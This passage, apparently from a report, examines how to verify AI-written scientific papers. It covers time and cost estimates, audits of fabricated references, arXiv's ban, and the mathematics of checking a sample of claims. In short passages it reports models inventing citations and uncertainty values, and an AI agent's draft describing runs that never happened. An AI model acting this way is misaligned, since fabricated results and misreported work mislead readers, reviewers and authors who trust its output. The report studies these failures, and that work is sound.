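Annotators labelled the claims in each paper, and every claim they considered flawed or questionable went on an agreed list for that paper as a "reference issue". The students had to give a location in the paper or outside evidence for each finding. Judges who did not know which kind of help a student had received then compared the findings with the list.

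The lists may favour FactReview somewhat, because the annotators started from claims its software had extracted, although they removed bad entries and added missing ones. That could explain part of its lead over Codex, but not why both kinds of report cut the time by more than 60%.

Neither group found most of the issues, however. The 36 papers came from a set of 60 with complete lists, which average at least about 23 issues per paper. (The 300 papers in the dataset have 3,050 issues in total. The 240 with partial lists have at most 1,683 of them, which leaves at least 1,367 for the 60.) If the 36 papers are typical of the 60, students reported at most about a quarter of the issues when working alone and about two fifths with FactReview.

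Some of this is normal, since a reviewer picks the problems that matter for a verdict and leaves out the rest, but an author can't be so selective. The 60 papers average 122 claims each, so 95.6 minutes comes to 47 seconds per claim and 24.8 minutes to 12 seconds, which is not enough time to look up a cited paper. The experiment shows that a report makes reviewing faster and better, but its times are far too short for sentence-level checking.

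In another part of the study, students did try to list and judge every claim in a paper, without seeing any software output. They found 68.3% of the claims on a combined list and marked 53.6% of those they found as unverified. Sometimes the evidence was probably not available to anyone. But FactReview reached a verdict on more than two thirds of the unverified claims, so the evidence must often have been available to someone with more time.

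### The price of a report

One FactReview report cost an average of $3.20 in model calls. The largest share, $1.17, paid for checking claims against the literature. When FactReview also ran the paper's code and completed at least one experiment, the average total was $14.40, including $10.30 for computing time.

That extra money often produced no usable result. Of the 28 papers with code, 14 got as far as a completed experiment, and only 8 produced a result that could be used to judge a claim. Missing data, missing model files and software that would not install caused most of the problems.

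When running the code did work, it exposed problems that reading could not. FactReview tested one paper's system for generating 3D city scenes from written instructions by running it twice on the same scene, asking for a "university campus" and then an "industrial district". Both times, the system passed an identical description to the part that draws the surfaces, which casts doubt on the claim that the text controls the result. Finding a simpler error in the same paper did not require running the code. The paper credited one component with the largest gain in quality, but its own table showed that removing a different component reduced quality by over three times as much.

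The reports cost very little compared with people's time. The 71 minutes that a FactReview report saved are worth about $35 at the DeepFact experts' pay of about $30 an hour. An author would still be unwise to rely on the report alone. Across the 300 papers, FactReview failed to flag nearly a quarter of the listed issues, marking 6.8% as supported and leaving 16.8% unverified.

### Seven minutes for one criticism

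*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports how long experts take to judge individual statements. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist decided whether it was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

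This work is similar to checking a draft, though not the same. To decide whether a paper really lacks a control experiment, someone has to find the relevant passage and understand it. The papers averaged 8,820 words, and most also had supplementary files.

Kim and colleagues put the work at about three hours per paper, but their totals suggest more. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of judgements, or 4.3 hours per set. Two scientists judged some of the papers. Counting both sets for those papers, there were 3,868 individual judgements, at an average of 7.3 minutes each. One expert's judgement was not always conclusive, since two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time.

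Even experts skip some checks. An AI reviewer opened the source code of a physics paper and found that the text and code left it unclear which calculation the authors had run. The scientist judging this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it would take too much time.

### What researchers check and what they skip

The eight researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed all chose to work with language models but did not trust them with sources. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," said a biology postdoc who used the models daily. The postdoc usually checked a suggested paper by copying its title into Google Scholar or an ordinary search engine. Others preferred tools such as NotebookLM, which link a statement to a place in the PDF.

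A title search can show that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a program for checking manuscripts, also raises the question of whether the cited work is reliable.

Some interviewees also split their work among several chats to keep old paragraphs from influencing new ones. This is one reason they had no lasting record of what they had verified. Without such a record, an author has to check the text again or assume it was already checked.

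*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate class at the University of Arizona in the fall of 2025. Seven first-year students each used models to help with an original project on galaxies. Most of them were specialising in other branches of astronomy. They had access to models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, several versions of Claude, and Gemini 2.5 and 3.

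The students looked up every source in Google or NASA's astronomy database and read the relevant sections so they could cite the paper itself instead of a model's summary. One student saved time by reading the abstract and asking the model which section the information came from. For code, the students compared the output with what they expected. One student had the model explain its changes every few rounds and looked for mistakes in the explanation. This is a weaker check, because the code can be wrong even when the explanation has no mistakes.

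The models returned a false citation, link or summary about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a 2025 study of young stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, and gave two links for it, but both led to a book chapter about the chemistry of the outer parts of galaxies. Errors in data were harder to spot. When a student asked for measurement uncertainties that nobody had published, a model often made them up as 10% of the measured value. Ten percent is an ordinary uncertainty, so a reader could discover that it was invented only by checking the original paper.

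At an error rate of about 20%, a list of 40 references would contain about eight bad ones, and the author would have to open all 40 to find them. The author would still have to open all 40 if only one were wrong. Better models reduce the time spent correcting errors, but the time spent checking depends on the number of claims.

Most of the students used the models for 5 to 10 hours in total, and about half thought the models saved them time. They saved the most time searching the literature, which some said would otherwise have taken days or weeks. These are impressions from a class of seven with no comparison group. All seven finished a draft paper, but none of the drafts was ready to submit by the end of the semester.

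### An estimate for a paper with 200 claims

If the time per claim stayed constant, checking 200 claims would take 2.5 hours at the pace of the CSIRO experiment's participants, who had the article already open and needed 46 seconds per correct judgement. It would take 24 hours at the 7.3 minutes that Kim and colleagues' scientists averaged, and 57 to 83 hours at the 17 to 25 minutes per sentence of the DeepFact experts, who had to search for evidence.

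Most of this range comes from finding the evidence. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a position paper on verification, describes the same difficulty for software. It cites tests in which checking a claim became substantially harder once the program had to find the evidence in a large open collection.

A real paper contains different kinds of claims, and its authors already have much of the evidence. The estimate below covers two cases for a made-up experimental paper. In the first, the author has the settings, logs and cited passages ready beside the draft, and in the second, the author has to find them.

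| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each, evidence ready | Minutes each, evidence to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own methods and settings | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| The team's own results | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| Other people's work | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Interpretations that combine several results | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Total time | 200 | 9.3 hours | 30 hours |

The rates are assumptions, some better supported than others. The one-minute rate is the CSIRO figure rounded up, and the 15-minute rate is what the Kosmos developers allowed for reading a paper. The 7 and 20 minutes for interpretations come from Kim and colleagues and DeepFact. The other three rates are guesses.

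Checking claims about other people's work takes at least half the time in both cases. An author could save some of that time by checking all the sentences that cite the same paper together. At the medical average of 1.56 citations per reference, the 60 claims would involve about 38 papers, and reading each paper only once would cut the 30 hours by about five.

The total leaves out corrections, the recheck after later edits, and any repeated analyses, which the Kosmos developers estimate at two hours each. It also assumes one checker, although the DeepFact experts missed many planted errors when working alone. A thorough check is therefore more likely to exceed these figures than to fall below them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) allows three working days, about 24 hours, to review each of 53 agent-written items, and describes that as short for a careful check of a paper-length draft.

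At $30 an hour, the check costs between $280 and $900. A machine report adds only $3.20, so its price is no reason to go without one.

Whether the model saves any time depends on how long the author would have needed to write the paper, which none of these studies measured. Suppose writing the paper by hand would take 40 hours, and producing a draft with a model takes 5, including the time to prepare notes and instructions. The model then saves 35 hours before checking. If the evidence is ready, the author still saves 26 hours after checking. If the author has to find the evidence, the saving falls to 5 hours, and repeating a few analyses would use that up. Checking cancels the whole saving at 10.5 minutes per claim, and at the DeepFact experts' pace, checking the draft would take longer than writing the paper by hand.

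This comparison slightly understates the model's advantage, because it counts a full check for the generated draft and none for the handwritten one. Someone who writes a sentence with the source open has already done part of the checking, but one in six quotations in medical papers is still wrong, so this does not replace a full check. Authors who have never checked their own papers this closely will see the check only as extra hours of work.

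## What authors must check: invented references and arXiv's ban

Few authors will spend 9 to 30 hours checking a paper unless someone requires it. Journals and preprint servers hold authors responsible for every error, but mostly let them decide how to check. They are strictest about invented references, and arXiv has banned authors for these since May 2026.

### What the rules require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that people are "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy of any content" they produce with AI. *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to "carefully review and edit" generated text and to disclose how they used the tools. Taken literally, the first rule requires people to check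 every sentence, since any unchecked claim could be wrong. But the committee describes no procedure and asks for no record, so an author who had read the draft once, attentively, could honestly claim to have reviewed it.

arXiv is a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. It lets authors use language models if they disclose it. Dietterich (2026), who chairs its computer science section, reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes "full responsibility for all its contents".

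Large publishers focus on disclosure. According to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, Elsevier requires a declaration in a separate section above the references but exempts spell-checkers, grammar tools and reference managers. Springer Nature wants the information in the methods section but exempts "AI-assisted copy editing". Readers can learn from a declaration that the authors used a model, but not whether anyone checked its output.

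*Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), asks journals to remind authors to "always read and verify the information they cite". An author who did this would find most unsupported citations. RheumNow describes a medical publisher's policy that forbids authors to generate or format references with a language model. Following that rule requires no extra checking and removes one cause of errors.

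Under long-standing academic norms, a single invented citation would in principle be grounds for rejection at a machine-learning conference, according to Fortune (2026), which reports that NeurIPS accepted papers containing them in 2025. Reviewers miss many invented citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found apparently invented references in 20 papers at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 papers in 2025 (2.59%).

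None of these rules explicitly requires a check of every sentence.

### A reference added during polishing

An invented reference can also appear after an author has finished checking. Maxim Topaz, who works on AI in health care at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that one tool silently added an invented reference. Topaz told Bove that, as an AI researcher, he knew about hallucinations, but he submitted the paper without noticing the reference. According to CBS News, the paper passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught the error.

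Topaz knew about the problem but had little reason to look for it, because he was using the tool only to polish the text. He could have found the extra entry in a minute or two by comparing the reference lists from before and after the polishing. The exemption for copy editing therefore looks risky, since a tool used to tidy the language can also change the references.

### 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers

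The experience led Topaz to look for invented references in other people's papers. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their colleagues (2026) published the results in a letter in *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication.

The audit covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, published between January 2023 and February 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that these papers contained 125.6 million references, of which the researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. Each identifier leads to one record in a database of biomedical papers. Software compared the title in the reference with the record, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar (Particle.news, *Lancet Audit*). A real title can fail such a search if an author has shortened it,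 so the researchers used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

The 4,046 invented references they found were in 2,810 papers. Most of these papers had only one or two, but in one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

The rate of fake citations rose from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers, or about one for every 175 papers in early 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* confirms that the unit is papers. The rate is easy to misread as per 10,000 references, which would mean one fake citation for every three or four papers.

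In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The share was one in 458 for 2025, and by early 2026 (the audit covers the first seven weeks) it had reached one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. Particle.news's summary of the audit wrongly gives this increase as "more than twelvefold", which is the increase in the number of invented citations per paper.

The true number of invented references is probably much higher than 4,046. As Practical Neurology notes, the researchers estimated the audit's precision (the share of flagged references that were invented) but not its recall (the share of invented references it flagged). They also excluded the 23% of references without an identifier. Publishers usually add an identifier after finding the work in a database, so invented references are presumably more common among those without one.

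### An estimate of 146,932 in one year

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections, covering 2020 to August 2025. They did not require a reference to have an identifier.

Their program first looked up each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. Many of the others were titles of non-academic sources, such as news reports, or titles that the program had extracted badly. Filtering out the non-academic ones with GPT-4o-mini reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%, and searching Google Scholar reduced it further.

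Some references were hard to match long before ChatGPT, so even after these steps, Zhao and colleagues did not treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they took that level as their program's normal error rate and counted only the excess in later years as hallucinated. This controls for false alarms without anyone judging individual references, but the estimate can't show which references are invented.

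| Collection | Main subjects | References searched | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central, 10% sample | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

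The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. Judging by the size of the PubMed Central count, the researchers appear to have scaled it up from the sample to the whole archive.

Both audits include PubMed Central, but their results are far apart. Papers in the sample have 51 references on average, so 0.27% is about 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 25 times the *Lancet* figure, even though the latter is from several months later. The references without identifiers probably explain much of the gap, and the *Lancet* audit may also have missed cases among the references it checked. The 0.27% may also be too high, because subtracting the old error rate does not remove false alarms that have become more common since 2022, possibly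 including citations of works too new to be in the indexes.

The evidence that invented references are increasing is much stronger than the evidence on how common they are. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024 onwards. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of language-model writing (a correlation of 0.44).

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller audit, examined 464 suspect references in papers on computing education and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. The researchers deliberately used a strict standard, so some of the other 434 may also be invented.

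### The one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, a week after the *Lancet* letter appeared, Dietterich used the social network X to announce arXiv's standard penalty for misuse of generative AI. arXiv's code of conduct already allowed it to suspend authors. According to *Nature*, arXiv had punished various violations before but had no standard penalty for this one until recently, and it publicised the new penalty as a deterrent.

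The penalty applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors left a model's output unchecked. The announcement's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and remarks by the model that remain in the text, such as an offer to change a 200-word summary or a note that a table's data is illustrative, with an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments".

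The author may not post anything on arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before the author can post it. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three such papers.

A detection program picks out suspect papers, and readers can report ones it missed. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, so one person's unchecked paragraph can get a whole team banned for a year. When a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv instead asks it to find and discipline the person who posted the paper.

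Dietterich justifies such a severe penalty by saying that with this kind of evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Data from Zhao and colleagues partly support him. They examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they had presumably rejected most of these papers for other faults.

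Still, an invented reference is not always evidence of unchecked model output. Many authors in Xu and colleagues' survey copied reference entries without checking them, and someone who copies an invented entry from another paper has been careless but may not have used a model. Topaz did use a model, but a single overlooked entry is weak evidence about the rest of his paper. If he had posted it on arXiv, arXiv could have banned him.

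### Hundreds of volunteers and thousands of cases

arXiv soon used the penalty. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that it banned a group of authors over invented references in May, without giving a number.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can keep enforcing its ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that Zhao's results imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. Staff would have to judge each one and answer the appeals. If arXiv punished only some offenders to save effort, authors would have little reason to fear the penalty.

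The numbers support this objection. If an offending paper has two invented references on average, the 3,353 invented references in August 2025 came from about 1,700 papers. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 submissions a day, and in October 2026 almost 4,000 papers were waiting to appear. At one minute per reference, and 30 references per paper as in Zhao's arXiv data, looking up every reference in a month's 42,000 submissions would take 21,000 hours, or 70 hours per moderator. Software can do most of these searches, but a person still has to confirm every case before a ban.

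Before the penalty, checks caught few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the affected papers.

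Zhao's data end nine months before the announcement, so they cannot show whether the ban deters anyone. The ban could have an effect even if it does not reach every offender, because a year without arXiv would be a serious loss in fields where most researchers read new work there. The loss would be smaller for someone who rarely posts.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. The audits suggest that it will mostly affect other people. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers with a small share of unmatched references. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, and almost a third had published none. Many of those at risk are probably inexperienced researchers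 who trusted a tool, and the later peer-review requirement would be hardest on them.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited every author to two new submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions had almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The limit is far easier to enforce than the ban because counting papers requires no judgement about their content. But co-authors can take turns submitting, and arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

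### Why other errors are harder to count

A program can check whether a cited work exists without understanding the sentence that cites it. References have a regular format, large indexes are available, and the answer is usually yes or no. Zhao and colleagues could also estimate their false alarms from older papers, because authors rarely invented references before language models.

Someone has to read the cited paper to identify an unsupported citation. At five minutes per reference, checking all 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit this way would take about 8 million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people. Language models could do the reading, but their mistakes would affect the count. The two model judges in *OpenBioRQ* differed by about five percentage points on the share of wrong papers, a gap many times the rate of invented references in most of Zhao's collections.

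Subtracting an old error rate would also work less well for unsupported citations. About one in six quotations in medical papers was already wrong before ChatGPT, so an increase of one or two percentage points could easily come from a slightly stricter judge. Zhao and colleagues did not measure unsupported citations, but they expect them to be more common than invented ones.

Wrong technical details are harder still, because outsiders may never see the team's programs and logs.

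### Papers that pass

arXiv's authors are responsible for all errors, but the ban covers only those that leave obvious evidence of an unchecked draft. With such a severe penalty, this limit makes sense. If one unsupported citation led to a ban, most medical researchers would eventually receive one.

The limit also gives authors a reason to remove the evidence, which takes much less work than checking the paper. An author can delete the note about illustrative data but leave the table, so the paper still contains invented results without the sentence that would have exposed them. An author can also replace an invented reference with a real paper on the same topic without reading that paper.

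Better tools will make invented references rarer even if authors do nothing. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI search tools and concluded that these tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the citations. They still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. The agents that rebuilt published papers also invented few or no citations when they had a real bibliography, but they made several major errors per paper. As such tools spread, the existence of every work in a reference list will become weaker evidence that the author has checked anything.

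The LoCoOp draft by Jr. AI Scientist would probably already pass arXiv's test. Every work it cites exists, and a reader cannot tell from the text that two of the three reported runs never happened.

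## What checking only a sample of claims can show

An author who can't spare 9 to 30 hours for a full check could compare a random part of the draft with its evidence and, if that part has no errors, trust the rest. Factories have long inspected goods this way. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Claims aren't destroyed by checking, so an author's only reason to sample is to save time.

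*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how confident a reader can be in a generated text when a checked sample of its claims contains no errors. That confidence depends heavily on the text's length and on how many errors a flawed text contains.

### Five checks in a text of 80 claims

A text has n claims, and the checker can afford to check b of them. This number is the checking budget. A sound text has no wrong claims, and a flawed one has f. The checker picks b claims at random, never misjudges one, and passes the text if all of them are correct. A sound text therefore always passes. A flawed text passes only if the sample contains none of its wrong claims, and the chance of that is

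> q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With ten claims, two of them wrong, and five checks, there are 252 possible samples. Of these, 56 contain neither wrong claim, so q is 0.22.

A reader needs to know how likely a text is to be sound once it has passed. If p is the chance that it was sound before the check, Bayes' rule gives

> P(sound, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

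Suppose a checker reads five randomly chosen claims in each of 1,000 texts and passes the text if all five are correct. Each text has ten claims. Half the texts are sound, and the other half contain two false claims each. All 500 sound texts pass, along with about 111 flawed ones, so 82% of the texts that pass are sound. If every text had 70 more correct claims and the checker still read only five, about 439 flawed texts would pass. Only 53% of the texts that pass would then be sound, barely more than the 50% before any check.

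| Claims in the text | Chance that a flawed text passes five checks | Confidence after a pass | Checks needed for confidence of 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 100 | 133 |

All rows assume that a flawed text contains two wrong claims and that, before any checking, the text is as likely to be flawed as not. Bańka and Chudziak give the figures for 10 and 80 claims, and the figures in the other rows come from their formulas.

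A longer text is thus more likely to pass a sample check, and it deserves less trust when it does. This can happen even if nobody pads the text on purpose. In the experiment with rebuilt papers, an agent received a prompt to expand its draft if the draft was too short.

At every length in the table, confidence of 0.8 requires checking half the claims, because q is roughly (1 − c)^f, where c is the share of claims checked. With f = 2, checking half gives a q of about 0.25. For long texts, Bańka and Chudziak also offer the approximation e^(−bf/n). It works well for small samples but gives 0.37 instead of 0.25 for 40 checks out of 80, so the exact formula is better for planning.

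Whether a confidence of 0.8 is enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound text gains V and accepting a flawed one loses L, accepting is worthwhile on average when confidence is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, this threshold is 0.8. Five checks that find no errors would then justify accepting the ten-claim text but not the 20-claim one.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on texts they assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. The results closely matched the formulas, which was almost guaranteed because the checks were random and the labels served as a perfect checker. The simulations included no model-written drafts or human checkers.

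### Why few errors are harder to detect than many

Suppose a checker reads 50 claims chosen at random from a paper with 200. If ten of the 200 are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 5%. With three wrong claims the chance is 42%, and with one it is 75%. Miyai and colleagues counted an average of about ten major errors per paper for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and about three for Codex with GPT-5.4, so a sample of this size is much more likely to miss every major error in a typical Codex draft.

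According to the general rule in *Odds Law* (2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that something is correct by the rate at which the checker accepts correct things, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here a sound paper always passes, so the multiplier is 1/q, where q is the chance that a flawed paper passes. The multiplier is 19 when the alternative is a paper with ten errors, but only 2.4 for three errors and 1.3 for one.

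Better models should also produce sound drafts more often, so a reader has reason to be more confident in a draft before checking it. After checking a sample of its claims, the reader may be quite confident in a good model's draft, but mostly because of the model's record and very little because of the sample.

When only five claims are checked, confidence falls less as a text grows if the number of errors grows too. In simulations with two errors at every length, confidence fell from 0.82 at ten claims to 0.53 at 80. When a fifth of the claims were wrong at every length, it fell only to 0.76.

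### Whether a clean sample vouches for the rest

In the model, a text is either entirely sound or has f errors, so a clean sample makes it more likely that the unread claims are correct too. But a clean sample gives no information about the unread claims if every claim has the same known chance of being wrong, independently of the others. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) explains this using a result that Alexander Mood published in 1943, which shows that under these conditions the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the remaining items.

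Suppose each of a paper's 200 claims has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, which makes three errors on average. The chance that the paper has no errors is 5% before any check, and 10% after a checker has read 50 of the claims and found them all correct. The whole improvement comes from those 50 claims, and each of the other 150 is as likely to be wrong as before.

Barnett was replying to two writers who had concluded that sampling is worthless. He points out that the sample is part of the batch, so checking it reduces uncertainty about the whole batch. But that is little help to an author who corrects every error in the sample, because any remaining errors are in the unchecked part.

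Real drafts lie between these two assumptions, because some are much worse than others. When Huang and colleagues tested their DeepFact results for statistical significance, they resampled whole reports instead of single claims, on the grounds that claims within a report are correlated. This correlation makes a sample informative about the unchecked claims. The more drafts differ in quality, the more a sample can reveal. If a model makes two or three errors in nearly every paper, a sample with no errors mostly means that the errors are in the unchecked claims.

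### A checker who misses errors

Bańka and Chudziak leave imperfect checkers to future work, so the following calculation is not from their paper. Suppose a checker catches each wrong claim with probability s, independently of the others, and never objects to a correct one. A text with f wrong claims then passes a full check with probability (1 − s)^f. If s is 0.6, roughly the rate the unassisted DeepFact experts achieved, a text with two wrong claims passes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the text was equally likely beforehand to contain two wrong claims or none, the probability that it contains none rises to 0.86 after it passes.

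Even if this fallible checker reads all 80 claims and finds no errors, confidence that the text has none stays below 0.9, a level a perfect checker reaches after 53 claims. If the fallible checker reads only 40, a flawed text passes 49% of the time, and confidence after a pass is 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a perfect checker who reads 40.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in company audits, makes the same distinction between sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, and nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. In one of its examples, confirming the debts recorded in a company's books cannot reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, checking every sentence of a draft cannot reveal what the draft omits.

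A second reader with the same catch rate would reduce the 0.16 to 0.03 if the two readers miss errors independently. But if there is time for only 80 readings of an 80-claim text, reading every claim once is better than reading 40 claims twice, which would let a flawed text pass 33% of the time.

Two readers can also estimate how many errors they both missed, using a method from *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976). If the first reader finds A errors, the second finds B, and C of these are the same, then the first caught C of the second's B errors, which suggests a catch rate of C/B. The total number of errors is then about A × B/C, and the number that neither reader found is about (A − C)(B − C)/C. For example, if one reader finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20, including 4 that both missed. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025)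 uses a mathematical model to examine how well the formula performs.

A single draft with two or three errors has too few to base an estimate on, so a team would have to pool several drafts. The formula also works only if the readers miss errors independently, which is doubtful because some errors are harder to spot than others. *hazards of optimal proofreading* notes that most readers recognise "adn" far more easily than a wrong cross-reference to an equation. In an extreme case, a set of drafts might contain 20 errors, of which 12 are obvious and 8 are invisible to both readers. Both readers would find the same 12, and the formula would give an estimate of zero remaining errors. The 8 missed errors could easily include swapped citations.

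### A course that recommends checking 25%

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University that requires students to check every reference a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude generates from memory. For tools that extract information from papers, such as Elicit, the course accepts a 25% stratified sample (one that draws from each group of items) as "sufficient verification for most research purposes".

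Suppose a student has a language model extract the sample sizes from 40 papers, then checks ten of the entries at random. If ten of the 40 are wrong, the chance of missing them all is under 4%. If two are wrong, it is 56%. Finding no errors in the ten would therefore let the student rule out ten or more wrong entries at the usual 95% level, but not nine. Checking a sample is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is working badly, but not whether a particular table is correct. If the table were equally likely to contain two wrong entries or none, the student would have to check 20 entries and find no errors to be 80% confident that the whole table was correct.

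Checking a percentage of the claims is still much better than checking a fixed number, because the sample grows with the text. If the text contains two errors, a 25% sample misses both 56% of the time, whether there are 40 claims or 200.

Gogovi does not explain why the rule is to check 25%, and the course did not test that figure. The 26 students who completed both surveys became more confident that they could detect hallucinations, but nobody counted how many errors they caught or missed. The rule also applies only to extracted data. Students must be able to justify every claim in the work they submit, and checking 25% would not be enough for that.

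### Choosing which claims to check

The case for sampling is stronger when the checker doesn't choose claims at random, because claims differ in importance. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a paper with a slightly wrong date is no better than one with an invented result. Under *AS 2315*, auditors should individually examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and sample only from the rest. They have to examine everything if the cost of doing so doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty.

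Huang and colleagues used a similar scheme to choose sentences for their experts. They rated importance from 5, for a claim the main argument fails without, to 1, for something irrelevant. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, claims that software has flagged get extra weight. If 10 of 40 claims are flagged and each flagged claim counts three times, the first pick is equally likely to be flagged or unflagged. Unflagged claims can still be picked, so the checker can find errors that the software missed. An author who used these quotas would check few minor claims, though, and could miss errors like the invented experiments in the Jr. AI Scientist drafts, which were in ablations and side analyses.

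Errors also tend to occur together. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models long tasks in which every item has one right answer, such as multiplying matrices. When 15% of a model's earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This could be partly because hard tasks cause errors throughout. But when the researchers altered correct items in a DNA task, the models did worse on later items, so errors also cause further errors. Mistakes anywhere earlier in the answer mattered more than those in the ten most recent items. The researchers did not test scientific prose, but if the same holds there, one wrong claim is a reason to check the whole draft, not only the neighbouring sentences.

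A claim's position may also help in choosing which claims to check. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unfaithful statements in long summaries are concentrated towards the end. But a paper's last section isn't necessarily written last. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, starts with the methods.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which claims are likely to be wrong. When Amit and colleagues compared right and wrong items within the same answer, many models gave the right item higher confidence only 45% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to reason step by step were more accurate, but their confidence was worse at separating right items from wrong ones.

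Other signs of risk can work well, at least when errors are common. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. With a limit of 144 reviews, choosing answers at random left 80% of the wrong ones unread. Choosing the answers that matched their sources least well left about 60% unread, which is close to the minimum because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers. Finding two wrong claims among 200 would be much harder.

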